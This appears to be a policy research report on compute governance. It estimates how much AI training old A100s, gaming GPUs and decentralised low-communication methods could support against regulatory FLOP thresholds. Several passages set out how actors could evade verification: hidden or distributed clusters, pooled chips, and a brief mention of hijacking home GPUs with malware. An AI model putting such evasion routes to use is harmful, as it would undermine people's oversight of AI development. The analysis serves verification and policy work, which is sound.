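In accounting, depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years its owner expects to use it. A company that pays $12,000 for an A100 and assumes a six-year life records a cost of $2,000 a year. If it assumed a three-year life, it would record $4,000 a year and report lower profits for those three years. The assumed life doesn't change how much cash the company paid or how the GPU runs.

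In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the largest cloud companies of depreciating their hardware over too many years. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that the companies were assuming the hardware would last five or six years, while Nvidia now releases a new architecture roughly every year.

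The companies disagree on how long servers stay useful. At the start of 2025, Meta raised the assumed life of many of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its own from six years to five and gave the pace of AI development as a reason.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied to Burry that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Mike Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out Nvidia GPUs, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

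Everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia can sell GPUs more easily if buyers expect to use them for six years rather than three. CoreWeave owns GPUs whose value is in question, and depreciating them over more years improves its reported results. Burry's fund had disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell. Kress's and Intrator's statements may well be accurate, but they describe selected chips and don't give the share of all A100s or H100s sold that is still earning money.

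Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made the most detailed case against long schedules. Nvidia had pointed to the resale market, where chips move from frontier training to inference and then to general scientific computing.

In the Princeton CITP analysis, Kshirsagar argues that this market could justify a five- or six-year schedule only if three conditions held.

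There may not be enough buyers for old chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales have passed $115 billion a year, and the market for older chips is far smaller. Many businesses rent AI services and have no use for GPUs of their own. A buyer also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that have old chips to sell.

Second, new chips must not arrive faster than the market can absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compares GPUs with Tesla's cars, whose used prices fell by 25% to 30% a year after the company cut the prices of new ones. He argues that each new Nvidia generation has a similar effect because it offers more computing for the same money and power.

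Third, rents for old chips should be healthy. But he points out that the H100's rent had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10, and concludes that rents for both the H100 and the A100 had dropped to operating costs plus a small margin.

That last conclusion is the weakest part of the case. Kshirsagar gives no figure for operating costs, and an A100 that rents for $1.35 an hour and uses about 8 cents of electricity in that time seems to leave much more than a small margin. The A100 also rented for 64% as much as the H100 with less than a third of its speed. Kshirsagar takes this narrow gap as a sign that both rents had collapsed, but it could equally mean that the older chip was holding its value well. His stronger point is that a chip can cover its running costs without ever earning back its price, which should worry an investor but gives the owner no reason to switch the chip off.

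### Rents in 2026

Rents for older chips then rose. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, reports that the price of renting an A100 at short notice rose 20% between March and September. Over the same months, the share of listed A100s that customers rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though cloud companies offered 13% more of them. Prices and quantities both rose, so demand must have grown.

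In August, Intrator said that CoreWeave had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. He also said that pricing for earlier generations was "at or above where it was years ago". Tom's Hardware attributes the A100's continued use to power shortages and existing infrastructure. A power shortage can keep old chips in use, despite their inefficiency, if it delays the sites where new chips would go. The contract shows that at least one customer wants A100s until 2029, but not that most A100s will still be in use by then.

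Ornn also puts the monthly price of a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the price for a single month, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. An A100 would be more than eleven years old when such a contract ended. These prices are analysts' estimates, not offers that a customer could accept, and Ornn sells data on GPU prices. Part of the difference is to be expected, because the A100 has already lost much of its original value and has less left to lose.

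The same study suggests that open models may help explain the demand. It estimates that, at full use, generating a million tokens with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model that uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, costs 12 cents on an A100, 15 cents on a B200 and 27 cents on an H100. For Llama 2 70B, which uses all its parameters for each token, the estimates are 28 cents on an A100, 16 cents on a B200 and 26 cents on an H100. The A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b come from different software set-ups, so the gap between them is uncertain. Ornn acknowledges that it has not shown that open models caused the rise in rents.

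The rise is evidence against Kshirsagar's forecast so far, but six months of higher prices during a boom are not enough to disprove it. The H100's rent had fallen by about 70% before the rise, and it could fall again if spending on AI dropped or if many new chips became available at once. But even a 70% fall from the A100's December 2025 rent would only bring it down to the 40 cents assumed above for running costs.

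Old chips are therefore unlikely to retire at the constant yearly rate that the dilution formula assumes. A few per cent of A100s probably fail each year while rents are high. But once a cloud company decides that a generation is unprofitable or too much trouble to support, it may withdraw thousands of chips at once, as Microsoft did with its V100 machines. A forecast based on normal years would miss the date of such a withdrawal, but using the withdrawal year instead would overstate how many chips normally disappear.

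### What depreciation says about availability

An A100 bought in 2020 and depreciated over six years has a book value of zero in 2026, but it can perform as many operations as before, and A100 rents rose by a fifth that year. A company may also write off working chips early because it overpaid for them or changed its plans.

A depreciation schedule partly reflects the owner's expectations, but changing it would not in itself take any chips out of service. If auditors forced the cloud companies to depreciate chips over three years, the companies would report lower profits and might buy fewer new chips. That would slow the growth of the world's compute, and old chips would keep a larger share of it for longer.

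A verifier has reasons to watch the market value of old chips whichever side is right. If Burry and Kshirsagar are right, failing owners may sell large numbers of chips cheaply, which could move them from a few well-known data centres to many smaller buyers who are harder to track. If Nvidia and CoreWeave are right, most old chips will stay rented to paying customers where a verifier can find them, but buying them back would cost more, and their owners could still use them for training when a contract ended.

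The useful records for estimating what a prover could train are therefore those that track the machines: serial numbers, repair and replacement logs, sales contracts, and proof of destruction for chips the owner says are gone.

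## What a fixed stock of old chips can still train

The million or so A100s and A800s that Nvidia has sold since 2022 are now only about 1% of the world's AI compute, but most presumably still work. The largest training run they could carry out depends on their number:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in a real run. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip performs:

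312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ = 9.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

About 10,300 A100s would therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP, 100,000 would reach about 10²⁶, and the whole million would reach about 10²⁷.

These totals scale in proportion to utilisation and run length. At only 20% utilisation, the whole stock would still reach 5 × 10²⁶. A nine-month run, about the longest that makes commercial sense at the frontier, would triple every total, so 3,400 A100s would be enough for 10²⁵. The totals exclude the A100s that Nvidia sold before 2022, perhaps 700,000 of them.

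### Legal thresholds and the largest known runs

One percent of this stock could train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that level, including GPT-4, which it estimates took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US order, would take a tenth of the stock. The first known model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

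Figures for 2026 are much less certain, because developers seldom disclose their training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the largest runs only as "likely" above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, by a commentator, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷.

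The table converts some of these levels into A100s at 40% utilisation. The last column gives the 90-day requirement as a share of the 1.02 million A100s and A800s sold since 2022.

| Level | FLOP | A100s for 90 days | A100s for nine months | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 10,300 | 3,400 | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21,600 | 7,200 | 2% |
| Revoked US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 103,000 | 34,000 | 10% |
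| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 515,000 | 172,000 | 51% |
| Largest 2026 models (commentator's estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,340,000 | 447,000 | 131% |

On paper, the A100s and A800s could carry out a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. That would be close to 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in a question the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened in September 2025 on whether anyone would train a model that large before June 2027.

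The same stock looks small beside a new data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, nearly five times that of all the A100s and A800s together. The largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025). The A100s and A800s could complete about 16 a month at 40% utilisation.

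The total is much higher if the old stock includes Hopper chips whose owners leave confidential computing off. The 4.65 million H100e of Hopper chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, nearly 30 times Grok 4's training compute.

Chips older than the A100 can matter too. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100s, was the leading AI supercomputer in January 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Each V100 has a peak of 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so Summit would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in 84 days at 40% utilisation. The V100's smaller memory would probably have made that utilisation hard to achieve on a large language model, but a few more months of training would have compensated.

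### Why one actor could use only part of the stock

Nobody controls all the A100s, so the stock's total compute is an upper bound on what one actor could use. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 1,290 servers with eight A100s each. The stock is large enough for about a hundred clusters of that size, but far fewer can exist, because many A100s went to universities in batches of a few hundred, like the 448 in Delta, or to cloud companies that rent them out in small numbers. An owner with 1,000 A100s would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

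In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He notes that a few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, which makes most of the world's compute fairly easy to track. But he expects chips to spread more widely in absolute numbers, and warns that states might stockpile them before restrictions began or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

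A government could requisition A100s from companies and universities on its territory. It would then have to move the chips to one site or use low-communication training, which tolerates slow links between sites. Baker and colleagues therefore list hidden data centres and large decentralised collections of chips among the things a verifier has to rule out.

Memory and the connections between chips affect what kind of model such a cluster could train. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so these would take about 6.5 terabytes, the entire memory of 81 A100s with 80 GB each. NVLink usually connects only eight A100s, so a single copy of the model would span at least eleven servers and depend on the slower network between them.

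A developer can ease this problem by training a smaller model on more text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, the best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that means about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. The same compute could also train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens, and the data structures needed to train it would fit in two servers. This model would probably be somewhat less capable than the larger one, but it would need less compute to run. Old hardware therefore limits the size of the model more than the total compute used to train it.

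### How better algorithms change the total

These calculations treat a FLOP as equally useful in every year, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Analysts account for this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a fixed cluster can do what used to take a cluster twice its size.

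Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year and owners retire a fraction *r* of the remaining chips. The effective compute of a fixed stock then changes by a factor of *a* × (1 − *r*) a year. Starting from *E*₀, after *t* years it is:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × [*a* × (1 − *r*)]ᵗ

The stock loses effective compute only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1 ÷ *a*. At *a* = 3, that would require owners to retire more than two thirds of the chips every year. Permanent failures seem to remove only 1% to 4% of chips a year. With *a* = 3 and *r* = 4%, effective compute grows 2.88-fold a year and about 24-fold in three years.

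As training becomes more efficient, the number of chips needed for a given result falls in proportion. If a model takes 10,300 A100s to train now, and efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model would take about 3,400 next year and 380 in three years. At eight chips per server, 380 A100s fill 48 servers, few enough for many universities to own.

When *r* is 4%, any efficiency gain above about 4% a year increases the stock's effective compute. The large disagreements over *a* therefore affect how fast old chips become more useful, but not whether they do, unless progress at their scale has almost stopped. But if cloud companies scrapped half of their A100s in one year, *a* would have to exceed 2 to make up for it.

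### How fast efficiency improves

Most estimates of *a* come from one of two methods. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. The other is to fit a statistical model relating compute, date and performance across many AI models.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
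| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | About 3× | Not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores from many benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× for the next year |
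| Epoch AI newsletter | Author's judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models rather than training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses open models' prices to estimate a hardware-adjusted gain of 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and notes that this is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for pretraining. According to Epoch AI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got 6-fold from its main method, but 10-fold and 20-fold from two others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has two headline figures, which differ only in how the author combined the trends for different capability levels. The median was 16-fold and a subjectively weighted average was 60-fold.

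These ranges are wide because there are few good data points. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month for a year, that would be an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. The difference more likely reflects two companies' choices than a month of progress. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors were using.

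A less skilled developer may achieve much less with old chips than their total FLOP would lead one to expect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Over the period it studied, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, but improvements that all developers shared accounted for only 7.5-fold. The rest came from techniques specific to a developer or a model, which an outsider with a large stock of A100s might not know.

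An outsider can close some of that gap through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the parent. MIRI's estimate concerns "catch-up" progress, the falling compute needed to reach a capability that other models already have, so it applies best to an actor who can query or download a stronger model. Distillation does little to help anyone surpass the strongest existing model, and a rule that kept stronger models unavailable would also prevent owners of old chips from using it to catch up.

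### Whether a fixed stock gets the full gain

Multiplying old chips' compute by *a* assumes that better algorithms help large and small runs equally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls such progress "scale-free" and states that efficiency and compute can simply be multiplied together only if this assumption holds.

In experiments with small language models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from the LSTM, an older type of network, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for changes they didn't test,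 such as better data, raised the total to a factor of about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early Transformer increased efficiency 352-fold at that scale. With the other changes included, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 20-fold. They concluded that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most compute.

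Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, from models with at most about 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding about small runs also has little bearing on a hidden data centre, since a single A100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in about 80 seconds at 40% utilisation. A cluster that can reach 10²⁵ FLOP has nearly 800 times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, so it would get the full benefit of Transformers.

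If much of the past improvement came from running the same few inventions at ever larger scale, a stock of chips that cannot grow will miss that part of future gains. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As training budgets grow, these models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A developer with a fixed budget who already uses mixture-of-experts gets none of that 63% annual rise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also infers that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

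*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, which suggests that the best scores attainable with the same compute barely improved. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

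Epoch AI also notes in its newsletter that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Cleaner, more targeted data could help a fixed cluster as well as a growing one. For a stock that cannot grow, a gain of two- to threefold a year is a safer assumption than the newsletter's tenfold, and the gain may be lower still for some skills. But even a 1.5-fold gain would far outweigh losing 4% of the chips.

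### Falling behind the frontier while gaining on a fixed capability

Old chips can fall further behind the frontier even as better algorithms let them train more capable models. If the compute used in frontier runs grows *k*-fold a year, the largest run the old stock could carry out, as a fraction of a frontier run, is multiplied by (1 − *r*) ÷ *k* each year. The efficiency gain *a* cancels out because frontier developers also use the better algorithms. The table uses *a* = 3, *r* = 4% and *k* = 5.

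| The old stock's capacity relative to | Yearly factor | Value | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier training run | (1 − *r*) ÷ *k* | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| A fixed number of FLOP | 1 − *r* | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| A fixed capability | *a* × (1 − *r*) | 2.88 | 24 |

On paper, the A100s and A800s could have completed a training run twice the size of Grok 4's in 2025. On these assumptions, they could complete only 1.4% of a frontier run by 2028. The decline would be steeper if leading developers kept their best methods secret or if those methods worked better at larger scale. By 2028, the same chips could also train many more GPT-4-level models than they can today.

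Some rules apply only to the most advanced models of the day. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring tests on each new frontier model to measure how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Old chips soon become unable to train the models that such a rule covers. Other rules set a fixed limit on capability, such as a ban on training any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon. Old chips come closer every year to being able to train a model that violates this ban, even if their share of world compute is close to zero.

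A threshold written in FLOP can serve either kind of rule, depending on how lawmakers update it. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. A regulator who cannot examine that many models would want to raise the threshold. If the EU raised its threshold fivefold a year to keep pace with the frontier, then in less than three years the entire stock of A100s and A800s could not reach it in a 90-day run.

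Barnett argues for lowering a threshold when the aim is to prevent catastrophically dangerous models, because developers become able to train such models with less compute. Eventually, small unmonitored clusters can cross the threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that now requires 10²⁵ FLOP would require 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, or about 380 A100s for 90 days. If efficiency rises 16-fold each year, two or three A100s could do it in the same 90 days, though a trend that fast can't be relied on to continue for three years.

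To slow this decline, the plan Barnett describes would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many efficiency gains depend on growing compute, a cap on the size of training runs would by itself slow those gains. The cap would not stop an actor with old chips from using methods that are already public.

### Running a finished model

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. He estimates the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 A100s with 80 GB each. If each copy used two eight-GPU servers, a million A100s could run more than 60,000 copies at once.

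A rule on training can therefore leave most small groups of old chips alone, but a rule on using a dangerous model would have to cover them. Shavit notes that people could copy such a model's weights without detection and run it on consumer GPUs, and his scheme doesn't address this. Barnett thinks it is far easier to prevent the training than to contain the model afterwards. He is particularly concerned about models that can do AI research, because running them could produce better algorithms, which would raise *a* without any large training run.

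## Consumer GPUs and training over slow networks

Gaming computers contain far more graphics cards than there are A100s in the world. Gaming cards probably can't attest, and manufacturers still sell tens of millions of them a year. Together, the best of them have a lot of theoretical computing power. But each card has little memory, and a home internet connection is roughly a thousand times slower than the network between servers in a data centre, so training a large model on these cards is much harder.

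### The stock of gaming GPUs

Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s in raw 8-bit computing power, which makes each card worth 0.33 H100e. That overstates a card's value for the many training runs that use 16-bit numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's speed at that precision.

The analyst firm Jon Peddie Research estimates that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). That is about a third more than the 9.5 million that TechPowerUp reported for the same quarter of 2024. The firm counted 11.5 million cards in the last quarter of 2025, according to GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*, and 11.8 million in the first quarter of 2026. At the average rate of these three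 quarters, manufacturers ship about 48 million cards a year. Nvidia supplied 94% of the cards shipped at the end of 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market*.

These figures are rough. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) mentions doubts about the quality of the firm's data and points out that shipped cards have not necessarily been sold. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Peddie reports a 10% rise in the second quarter of 2026, but 12.5 million is only 6% more than 11.8 million.

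Peddie forecasts an installed base of 193 million cards in 2030. If the 2.5% yearly decline in the same forecast refers to the installed base, there were about 219 million cards in 2025. The table rounds this to 200 million. Peddie doesn't break the total down by model, so the table shows three assumed shares for high-end cards and uses the same assumed shares for new shipments.

| Assumed share of high-end cards | High-end cards in use (millions) | H100e in use (millions) | H100e added each year (millions) |
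|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 20 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

The smaller shares are more plausible, because the RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch and few gamers are likely to own a card of its class. But even at a 1% share, gaming cards would have about twice the total H100e of all the A100s and A800s sold since 2022. At 5%, they would have a tenth of the H100e of the mid-2026 data-centre stock.

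Gaming cards will not disappear with time, because gamers who discard an old card usually buy a faster one. By contrast, the number of A100s can only fall, since production has ended. Peddie reports that sales of high-end gaming cards jumped in 2026 even as prices rose, perhaps because buyers expected further increases. The total compute in gaming cards is not shrinking, though their share of world compute probably is, because data-centre sales are growing much faster.

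### Why raw speed is not enough

Memory is the first obstacle. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the 24 GB on an RTX 4090 can hold the training state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. A 72-billion-parameter model would need 48 such cards for its training state alone. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) notes that most decentralised methods put a full copy of the model at every site, so they still need GPUs with a lot of memory. Its own method gives each machine only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The method trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate L40S cards, which are data-centre products with 48 GB each.

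Splitting a bigger model across many cards creates traffic between them, and Nvidia's recent gaming cards have no NVLink to carry it. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measured how slow links affect context parallelism, in which each GPU handles part of a long text. Eight A100s trained an 800-million-parameter model more than 20 times as slowly over 300 Mbit/s connections as over a 100 Gbit/s network. At the slower speed, the run would have taken over 150 days. Compressing the traffic made training over the slow connections almost as fast as over the 100 Gbit/s network.

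An owner could avoid training over the internet by putting the cards in one building, but that would be an inefficient data centre, which a verifier might find by its power use. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so 10,000 of them would draw up to 4.5 megawatts, not counting the host computers and cooling. Cards left in people's homes are harder to notice, but they are connected only by the internet, and they become unavailable when their owners switch them off, play games on them or lose their connections.

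The owners also have to agree to take part. A public project can attract them with payment or a cause. A government or company that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would have to recruit thousands of strangers without any of them telling a verifier. Otherwise, it would have to infect their computers with malware and hope nobody noticed a graphics card running at full power for months.

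### How much data one training step moves

In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own batch of text. The gradient contains one number per parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter. The machines must average their gradients before any of them can take the next step.

The traffic is easy to calculate for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that the company Pluralis Research trained over the internet in 2026. Each gradient has 8.6 billion numbers of 32 bits, and averaging moves roughly twice that volume through each machine's connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 Mbit/s as a typical home upload speed. One exchange would then take:

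2 × 8.6 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) = 9,170 seconds, or about two and a half hours

Pluralis-8B was trained for 60,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would have taken about 17 years. The actual run took 40 days, or less than a minute per step.

The time needed for each exchange grows in proportion to the model's size. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need eight days per exchange and about 5,000 years for the whole training run. The largest model that home connections could synchronise in ten minutes would have about 600 million parameters.

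### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training reduces both the number of exchanges and the size of each one. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, is the basis of most large attempts. With the compression that later versions added, a round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
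3. The site compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its update for the round.
4. It compresses the update by keeping only the largest changes and storing them with few bits. It saves whatever it left out and adds that to its next update, so the information arrives late instead of disappearing.
5. The sites exchange compressed updates, average them and apply the result, which gives every site the same model again for the next round.

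The DiLoCo paper found that sites could train separately for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts network traffic 500-fold. The result isn't mathematically the same as ordinary training, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart until the next exchange.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind in detail. Each site trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. It then divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, each with 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the full update for the 72-billion-parameter model from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time training.

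A home user would be unlikely to have either the connection or the GPUs to take part in this training run. Lidin and colleagues assume limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads at each node, which seem within reach of a good home connection. At 500 Mbit/s, though, each of the 20 sites would need about ten minutes to download the other 19 updates. The reported 70 seconds makes sense if the limits applied to each of a site's eight GPUs, which would give the site 4 Gbit/s.

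The other approach splits the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis divided the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B among seven stages and assigned several machines to each stage. A batch of text passes through one machine per stage, and the corrections travel back along the same path. No machine needs room for the full model, but every batch creates network traffic. Avraham and colleagues therefore built the model so that the data passing between stages is a hundredth of its usual size.

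The machines within a stage also have to keep their copies of the layers similar. Every 20 steps, they average a random 5% of their parameters while training continues. For a single layer, that means sending about 0.5 gigabits instead of 10. If a machine drops out during the averaging, the others continue with a partial average.

### The largest public runs

The table lists the main publicly described training runs done over the internet. INTELLECT-1 was the largest of the early ones. The compute totals for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The last column uses each project's own definition of efficiency, so its figures aren't directly comparable.

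| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | 82% of time spent training |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not established | Not established |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2025–26) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites with at least 8 B200s each | 94.5% of time spent training |
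| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 65% of data-centre speed while training |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 100 gaming, workstation and L40S cards at a time | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of peak speed |

INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B all used data-centre chips, and only Pluralis-8B made much use of gaming cards. Outside contributors supplied 330 machines over its 40 days. Of these, 55% had an RTX 4090 or its successor, the RTX 5090, 22% had an L40S, and the rest had workstation cards. At most about 60 contributors took part at once. Pluralis itself ran another 44 machines, including all those in the first and last stages, which together provided 30% of the run's computing power.

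Pluralis-8B shows that gaming cards can train a useful-sized model over the internet, but a small H100 cluster could have done the same work. All the GPUs in the run had a combined peak 16-bit speed of about 40 H100s. Since they worked at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster, about 26 H100s in a data centre would have trained the model just as fast, and a developer could get that many by renting four standard servers.

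The contributors came and went constantly. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including many departures that happened at once. The training loss, a measure of the model's errors, rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. It stayed close to that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. That run used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from compression.

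This small run attracted more volunteers than it had room for. People at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and Pluralis turned away two thirds of them, mostly because the run was full. Volunteers needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory and a download speed of 200 Mbit/s.

Orion-100B is more relevant to old data-centre chips. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes splitting a model of 100 billion parameters into 16 stages, with one A100 per stage, and running three copies of it. Macrocosmos rented the chips singly from several providers, across five US data centres. It stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run demonstrated speed but didn't produce a finished model. The chips worked at 65% of data-centre speed, excluding pauses to synchronise the copies. Those pauses took 18% of the time, and including them lowers the figure to about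 53%.

An actor with A100s in many small clusters could therefore combine them without moving them. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would take about 16,400 A100s at the speed Orion achieved, compared with 10,300 at a single site. This assumes that a method tested on 48 chips would work on thousands. Cruz says Macrocosmos next wants to mix different types of hardware, including chips that frontier developers consider obsolete.

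### What the lost efficiency means for a threshold

Speed is only part of the loss. When more sites train separately between exchanges, each operation improves the model less. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect on quality as losing a third of the training compute. In other words, the run needed 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then *n* sites need this many times the compute of one site:

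1.5^(log₈ *n*)

For 10,000 sites, that is about 6. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like that scale.

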